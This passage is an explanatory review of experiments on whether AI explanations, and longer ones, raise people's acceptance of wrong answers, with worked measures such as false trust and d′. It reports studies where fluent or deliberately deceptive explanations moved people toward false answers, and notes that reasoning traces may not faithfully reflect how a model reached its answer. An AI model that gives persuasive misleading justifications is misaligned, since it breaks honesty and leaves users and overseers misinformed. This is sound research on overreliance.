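# Do longer AI explanations, or ones with more steps, lead people to accept wrong answers?

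## How do experiments measure whether an explanation makes people accept wrong answers?

ChatGPT and similar assistants run on large language models (LLMs), computer programs that learn from a very large body of text to produce text of their own. When these assistants answer a question, they usually add supporting detail, a derivation, or a display of the steps that came before the answer. Researchers who study how people use these systems call this added text an explanation, or sometimes a rationale. Assistants also give wrong answers, often with explanations that read as fluently as those for correct answers. In this literature, overreliance means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong.

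An explanation could make people either less or more likely to accept a wrong answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, used questions such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more times than Tokyo. It has, by three Games to two. An assistant might wrongly answer "no" and explain that Paris held the Games in 1900 and 1924, and Tokyo in 1964 and 2020. A reader who remembers the 2024 Paris Games would see the mistake, which would be harder to spot from a bare "no". A reader who has forgotten them would see four correct dates that seem to support the answer, and might become more convinced of it. Researchers have a fairly standard experiment for measuring how many readers catch such mistakes and how many accept them.

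### The standard experiment

These experiments are based on psychologists' work on how people take advice from each other. In the judge-advisor framework, a "judge" receives advice from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes this framework as the basis for much of the work on reliance. Researchers use an AI as the advisor, make sure that some of its advice is wrong, and vary the text that comes with the advice.

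Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran a typical experiment of this kind. They used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance examination and recruited high-school graduates, who know enough to follow an explanation but probably not enough to solve the problem. Each participant saw eight problems with an AI's answer to each. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, so differences between groups on those four could not come from some groups getting harder problems. The other four varied at random from person to person, so that the findings would not depend on just a few problems.

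The participants were in five groups of 25, which differed only in what they saw beside the AI's answer. One group saw only the answer. The other four also saw, respectively, the text the model produced before answering, a summary of that text, an argument that the answer was correct, and arguments both for and against it. After each problem, participants said whether the answer was correct and how confident they were. They received three dollars plus 25 cents for each correct judgment, so accepting all eight answers without reading would earn one dollar of a possible two in bonuses.

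Palod and colleagues deliberately used an AI that was wrong half the time, which is much less accurate than what most people use. They did this because people who accept every answer from a nearly perfect AI are nearly always right, so every kind of explanation looks harmless. Making half the answers wrong also yields as many judgments of wrong answers as of right ones, and a study of overreliance needs judgments of wrong answers.

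Kim and colleagues showed all 308 participants answers with and without explanations. They also varied whether the answer was right and whether it came with clickable sources, and tested every combination. They prepared every response in advance and attributed it to a fictitious model named Theta, which gave them full control over the text. Comparing each person's reactions to both kinds of answer removes a lot of noise, since some people accept more answers than others do. The drawback is that someone who has just read three explained answers may distrust the fourth only because it lacks an explanation.

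The explanations in these experiments come from several sources. Some are reasoning traces, or chains of thought, which are the long step-by-step texts that LLMs called reasoning models produce before their answers. Palod and colleagues could show people the whole trace from DeepSeek's R1 because that model exposes it. They note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to give users a shortened rewrite instead, called a reasoning summary. Other explanations are post-hoc, meaning that someone prompts a model to justify an answer that it or another model has already given. None of these texts is necessarily a faithful account of how the model reached its answer, and Kim and colleagues leave faithfulness out of their definition of an explanation. Human feedback training also affects the style of explanations. In this training, people rate or compare a model's outputs, and the developer adjusts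 the model towards the outputs that people rated highly or preferred. Because people cannot rate everything, developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings and score outputs during training. This process tends to produce more of whatever raters like in an explanation.

### Judging an answer, or giving one

Palod and colleagues asked participants to judge the AI's answer, so accepting it meant saying it was correct. Kim and colleagues asked people to answer the question themselves with the AI's response in view. In this design, a person's answer counts as acceptance when it matches the AI's.

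These tasks may not produce the same behaviour. "Is this answer correct?" asks participants to check the AI's answer and reminds them that it could be wrong. Participants who have to answer a question themselves can rely on the AI's text, skim it or ignore it, which is closer to ordinary use. But if their answer matches the AI's wrong answer, the AI may not have caused the match. On the Olympics question, a person who already believed that Tokyo was level with Paris would say "no" with or without the AI, and the researcher would still count that as accepting a wrong answer.

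Asking people to answer both before and after they see the AI's advice removes most of this ambiguity. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people rely on AI advice appropriately, and 20 of them used some version of this design. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes four possible outcomes when the person and the AI disagree at first and one of them is right. A person who was right can keep their answer or switch to the AI's wrong one, and a person who was wrong can switch to the AI's right answer or keep their own. If the person's first answer already matches the AI's, researchers cannot infer reliance from the final answer.

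Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, give another reason to collect the person's own answer first. Researchers can then compare how well people do with the AI's help against how well the person alone, the AI alone, or the best possible combination of both would do.

The answer-first design also has drawbacks. People who have already committed to an answer may defend it, and many users turn to an assistant because they have no answer yet. As a compromise, Palod and colleagues asked participants how familiar each problem was, and only those who claimed to know the answer immediately had to write it down before they saw the AI's.

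### Counting acceptances

From the decisions researchers calculate several rates, and much of the confusion in this field comes from treating one as if it were another. Call the share of right AI answers that people accept H, the right-answer acceptance rate, and the share of wrong AI answers that people accept F, the wrong-answer acceptance rate. Palod and colleagues report the same quantities under the names "correct judgment" and "misjudgment". F is the direct measure of overreliance. If p is the share of the AI's answers that are right, then:

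- agreement, the share of all AI answers that people accept, is pH + (1 − p)F;
- accuracy, the share of all judgments that are correct (accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one), is pH + (1 − p)(1 − F);
- false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, is (1 − p)F divided by agreement.

The wrong-answer acceptance rate (F) is easy to confuse with false trust. F is the share of wrong answers that people accepted, while false trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. False trust depends heavily on how often the AI errs, and it tends to be low for very cautious people. For example, someone who accepts only one of eight answers has a false trust of zero if that answer is correct.

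Some studies collect finer judgments than yes or no. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had participants read an LLM's explanation and state the probability that its answer was correct. They compared this with the probability the model assigned to its own answer. In their illustrative example, the model's confidence is 0.46 and the reader's is 0.95. They define the calibration gap as the difference between how well people's confidence and the model's confidence match actual accuracy. They separately measure how well people and models can tell likely right answers from likely wrong ones. Someone who says "60%" about every answer from an AI that is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated but hasn't distinguished the right answers from the wrong ones.

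Confidence in the AI's answer also differs from confidence in one's own decision. Someone who firmly rejects an answer is confident in their decision but not in the answer. Ratings of trust in the system are an even less direct measure of whether people accept wrong answers. Raees and Papangelis stress that people may report high trust in an AI without accepting its right answers and rejecting its wrong ones.

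### Discrimination and acceptance bias

If an explanation raises acceptance of wrong answers by ten points, it may have made the wrong answers in particular look better, or it may have made people more willing to accept any answer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgments under uncertainty, separates these possibilities. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies it to advice from AI, treating right advice as the signal and wrong advice as noise.

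The theory starts from a simple picture. Each answer leaves a person with some degree of conviction that it is correct. Right answers leave more conviction on average than wrong ones, but the two spread out in overlapping bell curves, so that some wrong answers feel more convincing than some right ones. The person accepts whatever lies above a certain threshold. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the centres of the curves in units of their standard deviation. Acceptance bias, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A researcher can estimate both from the acceptance rates:

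d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. A person who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones accepts both equally often, so H equals F and d′ is zero. The value of c is negative when a person tends to accept answers and positive when they tend to reject them.

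Measuring how much evidence people want before they decide is useful because a change in presentation can shift this threshold without changing accuracy or agreement. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticises evaluations of AI-assisted decisions because accuracy and agreement do not reveal such a shift.

If a participant accepts all four right answers, d′ can't be calculated directly, because H is 100% and z of 100% is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can spot AI teammates, handles the same problem by adding half an acceptance to the count and one to the number of items. Four out of four then becomes 4.5 out of 5, or 90%, and none out of four becomes 10%. With only four right and four wrong items, the highest d′ anyone can reach this way is 2.56. The formulas also assume that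 the bell curves are equally wide. If they are not, a person who only moves the threshold will appear to gain or lose discrimination. Researchers can check this by collecting confidence ratings, setting the cut-off for "accept" at several levels, and seeing whether each gives the same d′.

### An invented example

In an invented example, two groups of people each judge 100 right and 100 wrong AI answers. One group sees a short explanation with each answer and accepts 70 of the right answers and 50 of the wrong ones. The other group sees a long explanation with each answer and accepts 80 of the right answers and 60 of the wrong ones.

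| Measure | Calculation | Short explanation | Long explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-answer acceptance rate (H) | right answers accepted ÷ right answers shown | 70% | 80% |
| Wrong-answer acceptance rate (F) | wrong answers accepted ÷ wrong answers shown | 50% | 60% |
| Agreement | all answers accepted ÷ all answers shown | 60% | 70% |
| Accuracy | (right accepted + wrong rejected) ÷ all answers shown | 60% | 60% |
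| False trust | wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted | 41.7% | 42.9% |
| Discrimination (d′) | z(H) − z(F) | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Acceptance bias (c) | −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2 | −0.26 | −0.55 |

A researcher who reported only F would conclude that the long explanation increased overreliance by ten points, while one who reported only accuracy would conclude that length made no difference, since the ten extra right answers people accepted offset the ten extra wrong ones. False trust barely changes. The signal-detection measures describe the pattern best, because they show that people distinguish right answers from wrong ones about as well as before but accept both more readily.

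Finding no change in d′ is weak evidence that people discriminate about as well as before, unless the study is large. If each rate comes from 100 judgments (about what 25 people judging four wrong answers each would provide), the difference in F between the groups has a standard error of about 7 points, even if all the judgments are independent. The difference in d′ has a standard error of about 0.26, roughly four times the difference itself. An experiment of this size could easily miss a real change of 0.5 in d′.

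An experiment's design also affects how over-reliance can be measured. Suppose that all the questions were yes-or-no questions and that the short-explanation group answered each one before seeing the AI's answer. On the 100 wrong AI answers, 30 first answers already matched the AI's and 20 people switched to it, for a total of 50. On the 100 right ones, 60 already matched and 10 people switched, for a total of 70. The wrong-answer acceptance rate is still 50%. Berger and colleagues count only cases in which the person at first disagreed with the AI, so their rate would be 20 out of 70, or 29%. Raees and Papangelis's formula for over-reliance divides the same 20 switches by all the initial disagreements, including the 40 in which the AI was right, giving 18%. The same decisions can therefore produce three different figures, so a reader who compares "overreliance" across papers has to check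 which measure each paper uses.

Discrimination (d′) also changes, from 0.52 over all the answers to slightly below zero when only the disagreements are counted. When people disagreed with the AI at first, they switched to its answer in 10 of the 40 cases where it was right and 20 of the 70 where it was wrong. In this imaginary group, people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones came entirely from what they knew beforehand, and weighing the AI's answer and explanation didn't help.

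So far, half of the AI's answers have been wrong. Suppose instead that the AI is right 90 times in 100 and that people accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the table. With the short explanation, they accept 63 of the 90 right answers and reject 5 of the 10 wrong ones, so their accuracy is 68%. With the long explanation, they accept 72 and reject 4, and accuracy rises to 76%. Accuracy rises because people accept more answers from an AI that is usually right, not because they have become appreciably better at spotting errors. Berger and colleagues derive a similar rule for people who weigh an AI's advice against their own judgment. A bias towards acceptance improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person and can worsen them when the person is more accurate.

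This is why a gain in an overall score should be broken down by whether the AI's advice was right or wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of explanations and the presentation of AI advice, does this and warns against treating a higher total as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

The calculation also assumes that acceptance rates stay the same when errors become rare, which may well be false. People who rarely see a wrong answer may stop looking for one, and F would then be higher outside the laboratory than in it.

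Whether the long explanation did harm also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Out of every 100 answers from the AI that is right 90% of the time, the long explanation leads people to accept nine more right answers and one more wrong one. That is a good result for trivia questions, but it may be a bad one for drug doses, where one wrong acceptance could easily matter more than nine unnecessary second looks. The pay scheme that Palod and colleagues used treats the mistakes as equally bad, at 25 cents each, although they also report a score that penalises accepting wrong answers more heavily. Judging the harm therefore requires both H and F, the AI's error rate where people will actually use it, and some view of how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one.

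## Does showing any explanation raise acceptance of wrong answers?

In studies that compare an AI's answer alone with the same answer plus an explanation, people usually accept wrong answers somewhat more often when they see the explanation. They tend to accept right answers more often too. The increase is generally smaller than the effect of the AI's answer itself, and in at least one task the explanation lowered acceptance instead.

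### The early evidence

Research on this question began before chatbots, with programs that might sort reviews into positive and negative and explain each choice by highlighting the words that influenced it most. Researchers hoped that people who saw the reasons would notice when the reasons were bad. Several studies reported that explanations made people more accurate, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in those studies was more accurate than the people it advised, often by a wide margin. In one study on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. When the AI is that much more accurate, people score higher just by agreeing with it more often.

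Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Participants decided whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions, and unaided people did about as well in pilot tests. The researchers recruited 1,626 crowdworkers, and about 100 people per group finished the task. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence in that answer. Other groups also saw an explanation, which was a set of highlighted words for reviews and an argument of one or two sentences for LSAT questions.

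Explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews, for instance, people scored 89% when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights supporting the answer. Explanations of the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right but, on beer reviews and the LSAT, less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

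Each beer review could only be labelled positive or negative, so anyone who mislabelled a review that the AI had also mislabelled gave the same wrong answer as the AI. The drop in accuracy on those reviews therefore means an equal rise in acceptance of wrong answers. The LSAT questions had four options, so a person could reject the AI's wrong answer and still pick another wrong one, which makes accuracy a less precise measure of acceptance there.

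Book reviews were the exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw an explanation were 5% more accurate than those who saw only its answer and confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people would not make the mistakes the AI made on these reviews. Participants found out after every review whether they had been right, so they could learn to discount this AI. In a sample of written comments, 30% of the people who judged book reviews said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% on the LSAT. This account is plausible, but the researchers did not test it. Everyone who judged book reviews also saw the same eight AI mistakes, and a different eight might have given a different result. The same caution applies to the beer reviews, where the result went the expected way.

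Better explanations did not solve the problem. One of the researchers picked out by hand the most telling phrase for and against each review, to set an upper limit on how good the highlights could be. On beer reviews, 70% of people who saw these highlights called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw no explanation. But the first group was not significantly more accurate than people who saw the AI's own highlights.

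### How much an explanation adds to the answer itself

Chatbots rarely display a confidence score, which gives people some warning of possible errors. Kim and colleagues showed people responses without one, which is closer to everyday use. They varied whether each response included a one-paragraph explanation and whether it included links to sources. Each participant saw each combination once, so every percentage below is based on 308 judgments. The last two columns are calculated from the acceptance rates.

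| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | Discrimination (d′) | Acceptance bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

An explanation raised the wrong-answer acceptance rate by 4.6 points when there were no sources and by 8.7 points when there were. The smaller increase could easily be chance, since its standard error is about 3 points. Taken together, the two comparisons give a rise of about 6.7 points with a standard error of about 2.4, which is reasonable evidence of a real effect. (Both standard errors treat the judgments as independent, which is only roughly true.)

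People also accepted wrong answers 78% of the time without an explanation, which left little room for an explanation to raise the rate. They accepted right answers without an explanation only 67% of the time. Kim and colleagues deliberately picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot test answered correctly, so many participants probably leaned towards the wrong answer before they read anything, which would explain the gap. With easier questions, people would probably have accepted fewer wrong answers to begin with, and the explanation might then have made a bigger difference.

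An experiment with medical students shows more directly how much of the harm comes from the answer and how much from the explanation, because the students recorded their own judgments before they saw the AI's advice. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues recruited 257 students in their clinical years at a Chinese medical school. Each student read 15 cases and, for each one, spread 100 percentage points over five possible diagnoses. The student then saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which was right about 73% of the time, and spread the points again, for a total of 3,855 decisions across all students. Some students saw only the recommendation, while others also saw clinical reasoning for it, such as the symptoms that pointed to the diagnosis.

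When students' first choice was correct and the AI was wrong, they initially gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 80%. This fell to 36% after a wrong recommendation without reasoning, and to 21% after a wrong recommendation with reasoning. The AI's answer alone lowered the probability by 44 points, and the reasoning lowered it by about 14 more.

Across all the cases, explanations raised the probability that students put on the correct diagnosis when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. The paper is an unfinished draft and gives inconsistent figures for these effects. The gain and loss are 4.3 and 4.6 points in the abstract, 6.3 and 4.9 in the main table, and 6.0 and 4.4 in the text below the table. The reported net gain of 3.2 points fits the figures in the text, while the abstract's figures would give only about 1.9. Both effects have the same direction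 in all three versions, but none of the figures is a rate of accepting wrong answers. A student who lowers the probability of the correct diagnosis from 60% to 40% becomes less accurate without necessarily adopting the AI's choice.

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) also compared a bare wrong answer with a wrong answer plus reasons. In this preregistered experiment, 589 people rated 20 trivia statements or news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). An AI then told them whether each statement was true, sometimes honestly and sometimes not, and they could change their ratings. One group saw only the AI's verdict, and another also saw an explanation. False explanations strengthened belief in false headlines, and weakened belief in true ones, more than a bare wrong verdict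 did. The experiment measured how far ratings shifted, so it did not directly measure how often people accepted wrong answers either.

These false explanations were deliberate, but they may read much like a chatbot's unintended mistakes. Kim and colleagues also produced their wrong responses on purpose, by asking ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct, and found that these responses resembled what it wrote when they simply asked the question.

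In another widely cited experiment, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims were true or false. The claims came from a game in which people write statements based on Wikipedia to fool other players. One group of 16 saw only the claims, and another also saw a short explanation from ChatGPT that included its verdict. When ChatGPT was wrong, the people who read its explanation were right 35% of the time, against 49% for those who had only the claims. Because there were only two possible verdicts, every wrong answer matched ChatGPT's, so seeing its explanation and verdict raised agreement with its wrong verdicts by 14 points. No group saw the verdict without the explanation, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. If the medical students are any guide, the verdict alone might account for most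 of the 14 points.

The groups in this experiment were also small. Based on the spread of scores that Si and colleagues report, the 14-point difference is about 1.7 standard errors. That is statistically significant by the usual standard only if one assumes in advance that wrong explanations can only do harm.

### Whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones

An explanation that raises acceptance of wrong answers could still be useful if it raised acceptance of right answers by much more. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding an explanation to a bare answer moved d′, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, from −0.33 to −0.17, or about one standard error. Both values are negative because the questions were tricky. The response bias, where lower values mean more acceptance, fell from −0.61 to −0.86, or about three standard errors.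 On these figures, explanations mostly made people more willing to agree. Adding sources raised d′ by about three standard errors and barely changed the bias.

Participants' ratings fit this pattern. On a 1-to-7 scale of how well each response justified its answer, explained responses averaged 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Participants also had fewer follow-up questions when a wrong answer came with an explanation. Only 28% wrote one they would like to ask, compared with 65% when the wrong answer had no explanation.

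Among the medical students, the reasoning was about as persuasive when the AI was wrong as when it was right. When students started with the wrong diagnosis and the AI recommended the right one, the probability they assigned to the right diagnosis rose from 8% to 75% with a bare recommendation and to 88% with reasoning. Adding the reasoning therefore moved them about 14 points further towards a correct recommendation, about as much as it moved students towards an incorrect one in the earlier figures.

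Khanna and colleagues express this by asking how accurate an AI would have to be to justify the change in a student's mind. If a student gives a diagnosis the probability p, and an AI with accuracy μ recommends it, Bayes' rule (the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence) gives a new probability of

pμ / (pμ + (1 − p)(1 − μ)/4).

The formula includes a 4 because it assumes that the AI's errors fall evenly on the other four diagnoses. If a student gives a diagnosis a 5% chance and an AI that is right 73% of the time recommends it, the student should raise that chance to about 36%. A student who raises it to 75% is acting as if the AI were right 93% of the time. The researchers worked backwards in this way from real students' answers and found that explanations raised the AI's implied accuracy from 84% to 88% when its recommendation was right and from 76% to 79% when it was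 wrong.

The researchers treat every figure above 73% as over-reliance, but this is too strict for cases where the AI was right. Students who can judge individual cases should trust the AI more on those cases than on average. The figures for the wrong recommendations are more worrying, because students should have trusted the AI less than average there, and with explanations they trusted it more. The draft contradicts itself on whether explanations made students worse at telling good advice from bad. Its text reports that a measure of discrimination fell, but the notes to the corresponding table show it rising.

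Explanations from people may work differently. Khanna and colleagues cite a study by Graeber, Roth and Schesch of people giving each other financial advice. Explanations helped accurate information spread more than inaccurate information, mainly because people explained their right answers more richly. If an AI explains its wrong answers as fluently as its right ones, readers lose that clue. Kim and colleagues created some of this similarity deliberately, by using the same prompt for right and wrong answers to keep their structure alike.

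In the experiment by Danry and colleagues, false explanations changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones did. This could be because someone who already leans towards the truth has little reason to change their rating after an honest explanation, while a false one has more room to change it. So the false explanations were not necessarily more convincing.

### What lowered acceptance of wrong answers

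In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding links to sources to answers that had no explanation cut acceptance of wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised acceptance of right ones from 67.2% to 73.4%. People who received a wrong answer with only sources took 1.4 minutes on average, compared with 0.9 for those who received a wrong answer alone. In written comments, 45 participants said they had gone against the AI when the sources contradicted it.

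But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the AI was wrong and sources were available, those who clicked one answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this gap may reflect how careful they already were. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, unlike some links that chatbots provide. Kim and colleagues warn that broken or irrelevant sources might make a response look more trustworthy without helping anyone check it.

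People also rejected more wrong answers when an explanation contradicted itself. Three of the 12 wrong explanations that Kim and colleagues used had this flaw. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one. The contradictions arose naturally in ChatGPT's responses to three questions, so the questions may account for part of the difference.

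Other evidence makes it more likely that the contradictions mattered. When people in Si and colleagues' study correctly overruled a wrong ChatGPT explanation, the most common reason they wrote down, at 41%, was that the explanation contradicted itself. Danry and colleagues found that people believed explanations less when the reasons did not logically support the conclusion. So people read these explanations critically at least some of the time, but they mostly catch flaws visible in the text itself. They are unlikely to notice a false statement that fits with the rest of the explanation unless they know the subject or look it up.

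Another group in Si and colleagues' experiment read ten Wikipedia passages instead of ChatGPT's explanation. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, at 73% with passages and 74% with explanations, but the explanations were much faster to read, at 1.0 minute per claim against 2.5. On the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, people with explanations were right only 35% of the time, compared with 54% for people with passages. When ChatGPT was right, people with explanations did better, at 87% against 79%.

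People given both the passages and the explanation took 2.7 minutes per claim, with no clear benefit over passages alone. On the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, they were right 43% of the time, 11 percentage points below the group that had only passages. The groups were too small to put much weight on that difference, but the result doesn't support the idea that people will use the passages to correct the explanation.

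Showing people arguments for both sides had mixed results. When ChatGPT argued both that a claim was true and that it was false, people's accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on claims where its single explanation had been wrong. On claims where the single explanation had been right, accuracy fell from 87% to 73%, because people now had to choose a side themselves. Bansal and colleagues showed reasons for the AI's first and second choices. People then agreed with the AI less when its confidence was low, but were no more accurate overall.

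### How far the result extends

Much of this evidence comes from crowdworkers who probably knew little about the questions they were answering. Someone who knows a subject well has more knowledge to weigh against a bad explanation, and the results from the medical students give some idea of whether this protects them. Khanna and colleagues divided the students into quarters by how accurate they were before seeing the AI's advice. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered the probability students gave the right diagnosis from 25.5% to 15.5% in the best quarter and from 9.2% to 6.6% in the worst. The drop in the best quarter was also larger in proportion. Practising doctors might react differently, since they have more experience of being right when someone else is wrong.

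Danry and colleagues found that neither cognitive reflection (the tendency to stop and question one's first intuition) nor low trust in AI reliably protected people from false explanations.

The form of the AI's advice might matter, but the evidence is thin. Half of the medical students received a single diagnosis, and the other half received a list of diagnoses with probabilities. Explanations of wrong advice lowered performance by 3.1 points with the single diagnosis (not significant) and by 6.6 points with the list (weakly significant). Khanna and colleagues suggest that an explanation turns an uncertain forecast into a convincing story. But the two effects differ by only about one standard error, so the experiment doesn't show that the form made a difference.

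The explanations in these studies were also short, from a few highlighted words to a paragraph of at most 180 words. None was a long reasoning trace like those many current models produce. The explanations usually didn't make the answer much easier to check. Explanations that do can reduce overreliance, as in some experiments with mazes.

Whether the extra agreement does harm overall depends on how often the AI is right. If the acceptance rates Kim and colleagues found when the AI gave no sources also held for an AI that was right 90% of the time, explanations would raise people's accuracy from about 63% to 72%. Explanations would raise the medical students' average accuracy if the AI was right more than about half the time, whichever of the draft's figures one uses. This calculation gives equal weight to a diagnosis the student misses but would otherwise have caught and one the AI helps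 to correct.

All of these tasks had one right answer that the researchers knew in advance. Kim and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to uses such as writing, generating ideas or automating tasks, where it is often unclear what would count as accepting a wrong answer.

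## Does a longer explanation persuade more than a short one?

If seeing reasons makes people more willing to accept an AI's answer, right or wrong, seeing more reasons might make them more willing still. Acceptance could rise steadily with each added sentence, or it could jump when the first reasons appear and then stay about level. People might also catch the most mistakes at some middle length, because a very short explanation gives them little to check and a very long one tires them. Trimming an AI assistant's explanations would reduce overreliance if the rise were steady, but would do very little if nearly all of the effect came from the first few lines.

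At least four experiments have compared explanations of different lengths. They used different measures, and only one, with 24 participants, counted how often people accepted wrong answers at each length.

### Longer explanations and confidence

Steyvers and colleagues tested whether the length of an AI's explanation affects how confident people are in its answer. They used three older models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and the small GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers picked questions on which the models' confidence ranged from low to high, so the models made many mistakes. GPT-3.5 was right on 55% of its questions, PaLM 2 on 50% and the small GPT-4o on 63%.

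Each model then explained each of its answers in nine ways, which combined three lengths with three levels of certainty. To set the certainty, the researchers told the model to mention that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". For the long versions they gave no instruction about length, and for the short ones they asked for as few words as possible. The briefest versions gave no reasons at all, only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". The median lengths, in words, were:

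| Model | Long | Short | No reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 115 | 34 | 9 |
| PaLM 2 | 64 | 24 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 24 | 9 |

The long versions were simply as long as the models made them when nobody asked for brevity, and that was still only a paragraph.

The experiment had 179 participants, about 60 for each model. Each person estimated the probability that each of 40 answers was correct, and saw each question in only one of its nine versions. The researchers showed each version of a question about equally often, so that hard questions were spread evenly across the lengths.

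Participants gave the highest probabilities to answers with long explanations, lower ones to answers with short explanations, and the lowest to answers with no reasons. Steyvers and colleagues report the strength of this evidence as Bayes factors, which are how many times more likely the data are if there is a difference than if there is none. They treat anything above 10 as strong evidence. With the data from all three models combined, the factor was 25 for long explanations over short ones and more than 100 for short explanations over no reasons. Length therefore very likely raised confidence, but these figures do not measure by how much.

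The extra text didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with the AUC, which here is the chance that a participant gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Participants averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons. The Bayes factor was 0.23, so the data were about four times as likely if length didn't affect the AUC as if it did. If ratings follow the bell curves of signal detection theory, these AUCs correspond to very low d′ values of about 0.14 and 0.25.

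Together, the two results imply that long explanations made people more confident in wrong answers. If confidence had risen only for right answers, people would have separated right from wrong better, and the AUC would have gone up.

However, someone can become more confident in an answer without becoming more likely to accept it. The multiple-choice questions had four options. A person who knows nothing about the subject and gives the AI a 40% chance of being right should still choose its answer, because that leaves only 20% for each of the other three. If a longer explanation raises the 40% to 55%, the person still chooses the same answer.

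Participants in the multiple-choice experiments also chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the AI's. When they chose a different answer, the AI had been right 39% of the time. Since the AI was right on about half of the questions, people must have accepted roughly 78% of its wrong answers and 86% of its right ones. These rates combine all explanation lengths and include a separate experiment with the models' default explanations. Steyvers and colleagues do not break the choices down by length, so their results don't show whether long explanations led people to choose more wrong answers. For the trivia questions, participants only gave probabilities.

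Another part of the study simulated an assistant that says it is sure only when the model's own confidence is high. The researchers kept only the ratings for which the stated certainty happened to match the model's confidence. In these cases, participants' confidence better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC between 0.65 and 0.69, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for default explanations. This gain is probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the cut-offs for "sure" and "not sure" that worked best on the same data. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, as they could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know what to replace it with.

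The long and short versions differed in content as well as length. One question asked what two carts have in common after one runs into the other and they stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly answered velocity. Its long, confident explanation included the reasons that the carts move together and that their different masses rule out two of the other options. The short, confident one included neither reason, and instead contained the false claim that collisions conserve velocity (they conserve momentum). The short "not sure" version contained an argument against velocity and ended with a different option as the correct answer, while the long "not sure" version included a doubt but resolved it in favour of velocity. Readers who trusted the long versions more could have been responding to better arguments or fewer contradictions rather than to length. Still, the extra content in the long versions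 did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

### One reason or three

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, measured decisions instead of confidence. In their preregistered experiment, 752 people played hiring managers. They saw each candidate's education and experience rated from 1 to 5, along with ten past hiring decisions they could use to work out what the employer wanted. A formula known only to the researchers determined which candidates were worth hiring. For each candidate, participants made an initial decision, saw a recommendation from a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct initial or final decision.

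After 20 candidates, participants also saw a third rating, for how well the candidate's personality fitted the job. This rating had the largest weight in the formula. The AI did not have access to it, and the researchers told participants this. Participants therefore had a good reason to overrule the AI when the personality rating favoured a different decision.

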